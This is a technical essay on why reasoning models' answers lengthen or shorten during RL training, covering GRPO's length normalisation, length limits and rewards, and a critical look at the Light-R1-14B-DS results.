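A length limit can train a model to write shorter answers even when its longer ones are correct. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, notes that an answer cut off at the limit earns no reward even if its reasoning is valid. Suppose a model would solve a problem in all four of its attempts, but two of them need 9,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the two longer solutions each get an advantage of −1.

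DeepScaleR began under these conditions. Luo and colleagues started from a distilled model that already wrote long reasoning, and its longest answers were often repetitive. *FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of DeepScaleR's answers hit the 8,000-token limit at the start of training. Some of these were probably cut off before reaching a correct answer. After about 1,000 steps, the answers began to lengthen again, so Luo and colleagues then raised the limit.

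The DeepScaleR and SimpleRL runs have similar length curves for different reasons. The SimpleRL model stopped writing unnecessary code, while the DeepScaleR model had to fit its reasoning into fewer tokens.

The choice of training problems also affects response length. Song and colleagues trained the same distilled model but began with problems with short statements, assuming these would need shorter solutions. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell to about 10% by step 160. In *PAEC* (2026), only about a tenth of the answers were too long at the start of training, and that share also fell.

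A tight limit on response length can reduce accuracy on hard problems. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes training a distilled DeepSeek model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The answers became much shorter, but accuracy on the AIME fell by 4.1 points. Before training, more than 75% of the model's AIME answers were over the limit, compared with 15% of its answers on MATH-500. If a small model stops improving on the AIME under such a limit, the cause may be the limit rather than the model's size.

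One possible remedy is to exclude answers that hit the length limit from the update instead of treating them as wrong. The survey reports that Skywork-OR1, another replication project, tried this and saw no improvement in scaling in the later stages of training, when the limit was about 32,000 tokens.

### Longer answers that solve more problems

Some growth in length reflects better reasoning. In the Countdown run, correct answers began to lengthen after step 88 because the policy was trying more combinations before settling on one. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the policy can recognise a solution when it finds one, ten tries solve about 65% of puzzles. Longer answers then earn more reward on average, even though the reward doesn't measure length.

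But responses also grew because the policy wrote more checking and second-guessing that led nowhere. Length alone doesn't show whether a retry was useful.

DeepSeek-AI reported that R1-Zero learned to pause and reconsider its work, which became known as the "aha moment". Liu and colleagues looked for this behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning. They sampled answers to 500 problems and searched for phrases such as "try again" and "recheck". These phrases appeared in answers from models in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Math families, but not from Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the self-reflection was in wrong answers.

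In a later study, they found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, already showed self-reflection. Training made this behaviour more frequent, but R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Self-reflection does not reliably track response length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems, answers shortened for about 1,700 gradient updates and then lengthened, but the number of self-reflection phrases did not follow the same pattern. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that answers also grow longer on questions that a model already answers correctly, so that growth cannot come from solving more problems.

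### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

The training objective also makes responses longer. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a longer answer gets less weight. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, GRPO weights each token by −0.01 in a 100-token answer and by −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages the wording of long wrong answers much less than that of short ones, and over many steps, the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

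For correct answers, the effect reverses. With an advantage of +1, each token of the short answer gets +0.01 and each token of the long one gets +0.001, so training favours short correct answers. The overall effect on length therefore depends partly on how often the policy answers correctly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this bias may explain part of the growth that others had taken for better reasoning. Their corrected objective, Dr. GRPO, replaces the answer's length $|o_i|$ with a constant $M$, such as the maximum length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. Leaving clipping aside, the weight on each token changes as follows:

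$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}}_{\text{GRPO}} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\,\bigl(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\bigr)}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}$$

Two wrong answers to the same question now get the same push on every token, so the longer one gets a larger push in total. This follows from the standard policy gradient, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

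Liu and colleagues compared the GRPO objective with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. At first, length and reward rose together under both. When reward growth slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length.

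Responses still grew early in training under the corrected objective, so the bias is not the only cause of longer responses. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the R1-Zero run, so it is unknown how much of the growth in that run came from the bias.

The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. The original PPO formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source versions they examined. One of these was SimpleRL's code, so the later growth in that run may also be partly due to the bias. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO with this averaging and concludes that, under common settings, it favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The paper also shows that the training loss fell as answers lengthened, and treats this as direct evidence that the loss drives the growth.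 This correlation within a run is weaker evidence than the comparison of two objectives, because many things change together during training.

### One model, opposite curves

The objective's role is even clearer in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, changing only the objective. The model's answers grew longer under GRPO but became steadily shorter under GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

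The two runs ended with nearly the same accuracy, despite very different length curves. The model's average accuracy on six tests of reasoning about images rose from 39.2% to 44.0% with GRPO and to 43.6% with GSPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to clipping, which keeps some answers from influencing the update. With their settings, clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing each answer's contribution by its length gives more weight to the short ones. The researchers cancelled this division by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. In a 7-billion-parameter text model, this raised the average length on test questions from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and the average score on four mathematics tests from 37.3% to 41.3%.

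Removing the division by length therefore made answers longer here, but it limited their growth in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results are possible because the division shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, and either effect can be larger. A small policy gets more of the same problems wrong than a large one, so GRPO might lengthen its answers more, but none of these studies tested this across model sizes.

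Changing the training data can also reverse the trend in length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image-and-text model with GSPO on a mix of science and chart questions, its answers became much shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems, the answers grew longer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, median length fell during training in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, whether the rewards were accurate or noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced answers to almost nothing. Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer made them grow without limit unless combined with a length penalty.

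The easiest way to make responses longer during training is to reward length explicitly. Xin and colleagues tested a bonus proportional to length. By step 54, 52.9% of answers reached the length limit, and accuracy had fallen sharply. A bonus that peaks at half the maximum length worked better. When they combined it with a check on format but not on correctness, answers shortened for 30 steps and then lengthened. The model averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the correctness reward, but more than half of that lead comes from two additional AIME questions.

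How response length changes during training thus depends on the starting model, the training problems, the length limit, the objective and any reward for length. A rise or fall in length is therefore not evidence of whether a small model has reached a scaling limit.

### The length at which small models do best

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested how response length affects accuracy in three small models with 1.5, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained many versions of each model, varying the method and strength of length control but keeping the number of training steps the same within each comparison. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

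The clearest case is the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Without length control, it scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. With a length penalty that was stronger on questions it usually got right, it scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The difference is only about one and a half questions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on four mathematics tests and two programming tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model is a partial exception because it did as well or slightly better without length control.

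Nohara and colleagues also recorded how often a model's most common answer to a question was correct. This kept improving as answers lengthened, so the decline in pass@1 did not mean that the models had become worse at finding the right answer. If a model tries a question ten times, gets the right answer four times and gives six different wrong answers, its pass@1 on that question is 40%, but its most common answer is right. With longer reasoning, individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often.

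A small model's pass@1 can therefore level off or fall while its majority answer is still improving. Shorter answers might then raise pass@1 with no change in the model's size. But in the much longer JustRL experiments, a penalty on very long answers lowered accuracy. That penalty was a different form of length control, and the best length may also change as training continues. A researcher who sees a small model level off would need to try several length settings, and train long enough with each, before concluding that the model's size is the cause.

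## The Light-R1 run in which length and reward rose together

In March 2025, Wen and colleagues released Light-R1-14B-DS, a 14-billion-parameter mathematics model, and reported that its answers grew longer during reinforcement learning as its reward rose. The model card, 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-14B-DS*, contrasts this with earlier runs on 1.5-billion-parameter models, whose answers had shortened before they lengthened. Wen and colleagues credited their careful choice and ordering of training data. But the gain in test scores was small, and they had also changed the reward to stop answers from shrinking early in training.

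### How they prepared the model and the problems

Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned long reasoning by imitating R1. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 hard problems with R1's solutions. To find these problems, they collected about a million mathematics questions, kept roughly 76,000 that DeepScaleR-1.5B often got wrong, and then selected those that were also difficult for a much stronger model.

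For reinforcement learning, Light-R1 used Big-Math, a public collection of problems with checkable answers. Light-R1 kept only the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model from the same project solved between 25% and 62.5% of the time. This removed many problems with wrong reference answers, because such problems look unsolvable.

The filter also suits GRPO, which needs both right and wrong answers in a group. With an illustrative eight answers per problem, a policy that solves a problem on 25% of attempts produces a mixed group 90% of the time. The chance of a mixed group is 98% at a success rate of 62.5%, but only 15% at 2% and 34% at 95%. The 14-billion-parameter policy was stronger than the model used for filtering, so its own success rates were probably above the chosen range.

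Training ran for about 220 steps, or three passes through the problems, with a limit of about 24,000 tokens. It took 42 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours.

Wen and colleagues call their approach a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier to harder material. The fine-tuning fits that description, because the 3,000 hard problems followed DeepSeek's broader distillation. The reinforcement learning used problems from one range of difficulty, and they describe no increase in difficulty during the run.

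### A gain close to the sampling error

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 69.7 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 52.9 |
| After fine-tuning on hard problems | 72.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| After one pass of reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 57.8 | – | 56.6 |
| After two passes | 73.4 | 60.5 | – | 56.5 |
| After three passes (released model) | 74.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
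| Reinforcement learning on a later dataset | 75.0 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 57.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points on AIME 2024, 1.3 on AIME 2025, 1.4 on GPQA and 0.1 on LiveCodeBench. The earlier fine-tuning had added more points on three of the four tests. On AIME 2025, fine-tuning accounts for 8.7 of the 10 points that separate the released model from the distilled one.

Each AIME score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 questions, or 1,920 answers. For AIME 2024, the earlier formula for the random variation in a test score, with $n = 1{,}920$, gives a standard error of at most 1.02 points before reinforcement learning ($p = 0.723$) and 1.00 points after it ($p = 0.740$). The standard error of the difference is at most $\sqrt{1.02^2 + 1.00^2} \approx 1.4$ points. The gain of 1.7 points is 1.2 times this standard error, and chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 12%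 of the time. On AIME 2025, the gain of 1.3 points is smaller than its maximum standard error of 1.6.

The true error is probably smaller, because the questions differ in difficulty. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, another 14-billion-parameter model, averaged 63.1% on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single passes. The formula gives 8.8. If the same ratio holds for Light-R1, the AIME 2024 gain is about 1.7 standard errors and the average gain over both years is just under 2, which would make a small real improvement likely but not certain.

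Wen and colleagues report that scores deviate by around 1 point with 64 attempts per question, and by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer. When they re-tested four published models on AIME 2024, they got scores 0.3 to 1.5 points below the published ones. They tested the earlier checkpoints only after the run had ended, so they did not choose the released model for having the highest score. But they did only one run, and another with a different random seed might have ended with a higher or lower score.

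The run on the later dataset gives much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning helped. The resulting model scored 6.1 points higher on AIME 2025 than the fine-tuned model, nearly four times the maximum standard error, assuming both runs began from the same model. However, the paper does not describe this dataset or show how answer length changed in that run, so the result can't support the claim about length.

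An outside test confirms that the released model is better than the distilled one. With answers limited to 14,000 tokens, *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) measured 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 50.5% on AIME 2025 for Light-R1-14B-DS, compared with 61.4% and 42.9% for the distilled model. The released model had fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

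### Why the length curve had no initial drop

Wen and colleagues adapted their length reward from one that Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, had designed to stabilise the growth of answers. In the original, the reward for an answer of length $L$ is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

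where $L_{\max}$ is the length limit, $r_{\text{start}}$ is the reward for an extremely short answer and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for one that nearly reaches the limit. In their main experiments, the reward for a correct answer falls from +2 to +1 as it gets longer, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −10 to 0. An answer that hits the limit earns −10. The aim was to make the model concise when it is right and to make it think longer when it is likely to be wrong.

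A mild preference for short correct answers can have a strong effect under GRPO. Suppose that all four answers to an easy problem are correct and receive rewards of 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6, with shorter answers rewarded more. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the small standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update is as strong as if some of the answers had been wrong, and all of it pushes the model towards shorter answers. A distilled model that gets many problems right could quickly lose its long reasoning as a result.

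Wen and colleagues clipped the reward for shorter correct answers, which they say was meant to prevent an early collapse in length. With a cap of 1.6, for example, all four answers above would earn the same reward, so length would have no effect. Wen and colleagues then report "No interesting length dropping in the beginning." The paper includes no run without the clipping, so we can't conclude from the curve that the choice or order of the data removed the drop.

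The filter might have helped as well. With fewer easy problems, there are fewer groups in which every answer is correct, and in those groups the update depends only on how short each answer is. Testing this would take two runs with the same clipping, one on filtered and one on unfiltered problems.

The comparison with DeepScaleR is also uneven, because DeepScaleR's answers shrank under a limit of 8,000 tokens, a third of the Light-R1 limit. The published curves are smoothed, which could hide a dip lasting only a few steps.

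Wen and colleagues don't give the constants of their version or say whether they kept the reward for wrong answers. If they did, length and reward could rise together with no improvement in accuracy. With the original constants and a policy that is right half the time, the average reward rises from −3.3 to −1.75 when every answer grows from a quarter to half of the maximum length. A plot of accuracy alone against training steps would show how much of the rise in reward came from correct answers.

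### What the cited work supports

The Light-R1 paper cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning scales poorly in smaller models, but the study does not support that claim. It mainly varied the reward model, which Light-R1 did not have, and its smaller policy gained more than its larger one. Light-R1's success at 14 billion parameters therefore does not overcome any limit found in the 2022 study.

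Research on distillation offers better support. Wen and colleagues cite DeepSeek-AI and two other groups for the observation that models of up to 32 billion parameters do well by imitating larger ones, and add that few teams had improved such models further with reinforcement learning. This is a real obstacle, but it concerns models that have already been distilled. Light-R1 used distillation first, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek-AI's claim that distillation works better than reinforcement learning alone.

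The strongest version of Light-R1's claim concerns data selection. The team could not reproduce the DeepScaleR recipe's success on the 14-billion-parameter model until, after weeks of investigation, they trained it on filtered problems. On this reading, the paper's contribution is the practical finding that a recipe that suits one model can fail on another, and that matching the problems to the model's ability can make it work.

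That is plausible, and it agrees with how GRPO learns. But the recipe had worked on a model about a tenth of the size, so small size can't explain its failure at 14 billion parameters. More likely, the larger model already solved many of the problems, which left more groups with nothing to learn from. Wen and colleagues also changed several things besides the selection, including the extra fine-tuning, the source of the problems and the length reward. They also limited the influence of tokens whose probability had changed sharply since the answer was written. These tokens had caused sudden jumps in the training loss. The paper gives no scores for the failed attempts, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered most.

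### Other runs from the same 14-billion-parameter model

Other teams improved the same distilled model with different methods. The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* project page, from the AI company StepFun, reports a run with plain PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It lists no extra fine-tuning or length reward. AIME 2024 rose from 69.7% to 75.2% and AIME 2025 from 49.1% to 60.0%, about the same final scores as Light-R1-14B-DS. If StepFun averaged 16 attempts per question, as it did for its other models, the standard error of the AIME 2024 gain is at most 2.2 points, so the 5.5-point gain is probably real. The page gives no length curve for this run.

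The team behind DeepScaleR also used reinforcement learning successfully on this model, for programming. According to the model card *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, they began with a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, raised it to 32,000, and excluded answers that hit the limit from the update. Patel, Ariyak and colleagues, who led the project, report that the LiveCodeBench score rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* notes that the model also reached 73.8% on AIME 2024, although it was trained mainly on code. That score is 4.1 points above the distilled model's, nearly as much as Light-R1 gained from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

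DeepCoder's answers evidently grew longer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens at test time, it scores 45.6% on LiveCodeBench, below the distilled model's 50.2%, because the limit cuts off more of its answers. With 32,000 tokens, it scores 57.9%, above the distilled model's 53.0%. These are final scores, so we cannot tell from them whether length fell at first.

None of these runs replicates Light-R1, since each used different problems and a different reward. Yoshihara, Inoue and Yamaguchi, in *Kaggle AI Mathematical Olympiad*, used data more similar to Light-R1's. They started with the same distilled model and included Light-R1's released fine-tuning examples, but they used fine-tuning for accuracy and reinforcement learning to make the model more efficient. An exact replication would need the filtered problems, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists the size of that dataset as unavailable.

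### Other runs in which length and performance rose together

Wen and colleagues claimed to be the first to see length and reward rise together in a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning. A month earlier, Yeo and colleagues had seen answers lengthen without a length reward in distilled models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The answers grew until many hit the limit of about 14,000 tokens, and training accuracy then declined. Adding a length reward made training steadier, but with enough training the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the repetition.

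The clearest success at 14 billion parameters is Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Microsoft fine-tuned the model on 1.4 million examples, many with reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and then trained it with GRPO for only 90 steps. Its AIME 2025 score, averaged over 50 passes, rose from 63.1% to 78.0%. The gain is more than 13 times its standard error. Microsoft chose the checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, so the choice did not directly inflate the AIME 2025 result. The model's answers became 1.5 times as long on average.

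The Phi-4 reward also had a length term. Correct answers received the full reward up to 25,600 tokens and less beyond that, so over most of the range the reward did not favour shorter correct answers. The reward for wrong answers rose with length, but only up to 3,702 tokens. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* attributes the faster growth of wrong answers to this design. But that increase can't explain growth beyond 3,702 tokens, and the objective also divided by answer length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. AIME scores during the run correlated strongly with length and only weakly with the training reward, so a rising training reward is a poor guide to progress on a test.

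Reward and length also commonly rise together in base models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and report that both rose steadily at all four sizes. The reward checked only correctness. In separate experiments, increasing the number of training problems from 7,500 to 57,000 raised both reward and length. Length fluctuated more in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the three smaller ones.

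In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the answers of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 training steps, while the model's accuracy more than tripled. The growth was less healthy in Mistral v0.1, where many answers ran into the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model gave longer answers as its score on AIME 2024 rose from near 0% to 50%, and the *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) reports that length and accuracy also rose together in a model of the same size.

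| Run | Size (parameters) and starting model | How length affected the reward | Reported change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 14 billion, distilled | Capped bonus for short correct answers | Rose with no initial drop |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | 14 billion, distilled | Lower for very long correct answers and very short wrong ones | Rose with AIME scores |
| Yeo and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion, distilled | No effect in this experiment | Rose until many answers hit the limit |
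| Hu and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion, base | No effect | Rose steadily |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion, base | No effect | Rose in most models |
| *DAPO* | 32 billion, base | Penalty on overlong answers | Rose |

A general report that length rose doesn't always show what happened in the first few steps. Still, Hu and colleagues saw length and reward rise together at 0.5 billion parameters, with neither a curriculum at the start nor a length reward. These runs make it hard to argue that a joint rise needs a curriculum or that small size prevents it.

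Longer responses also do not guarantee better answers. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding longer responses in a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Small models can also improve without writing more. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.0% to 39.6%, while its average answer shrank from 16,531 to 13,054 tokens. On the easier MATH-500, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.6% and its average answer grew from 5,399 to 7,138 tokens, so length and accuracy rose together on only one of the two tests.
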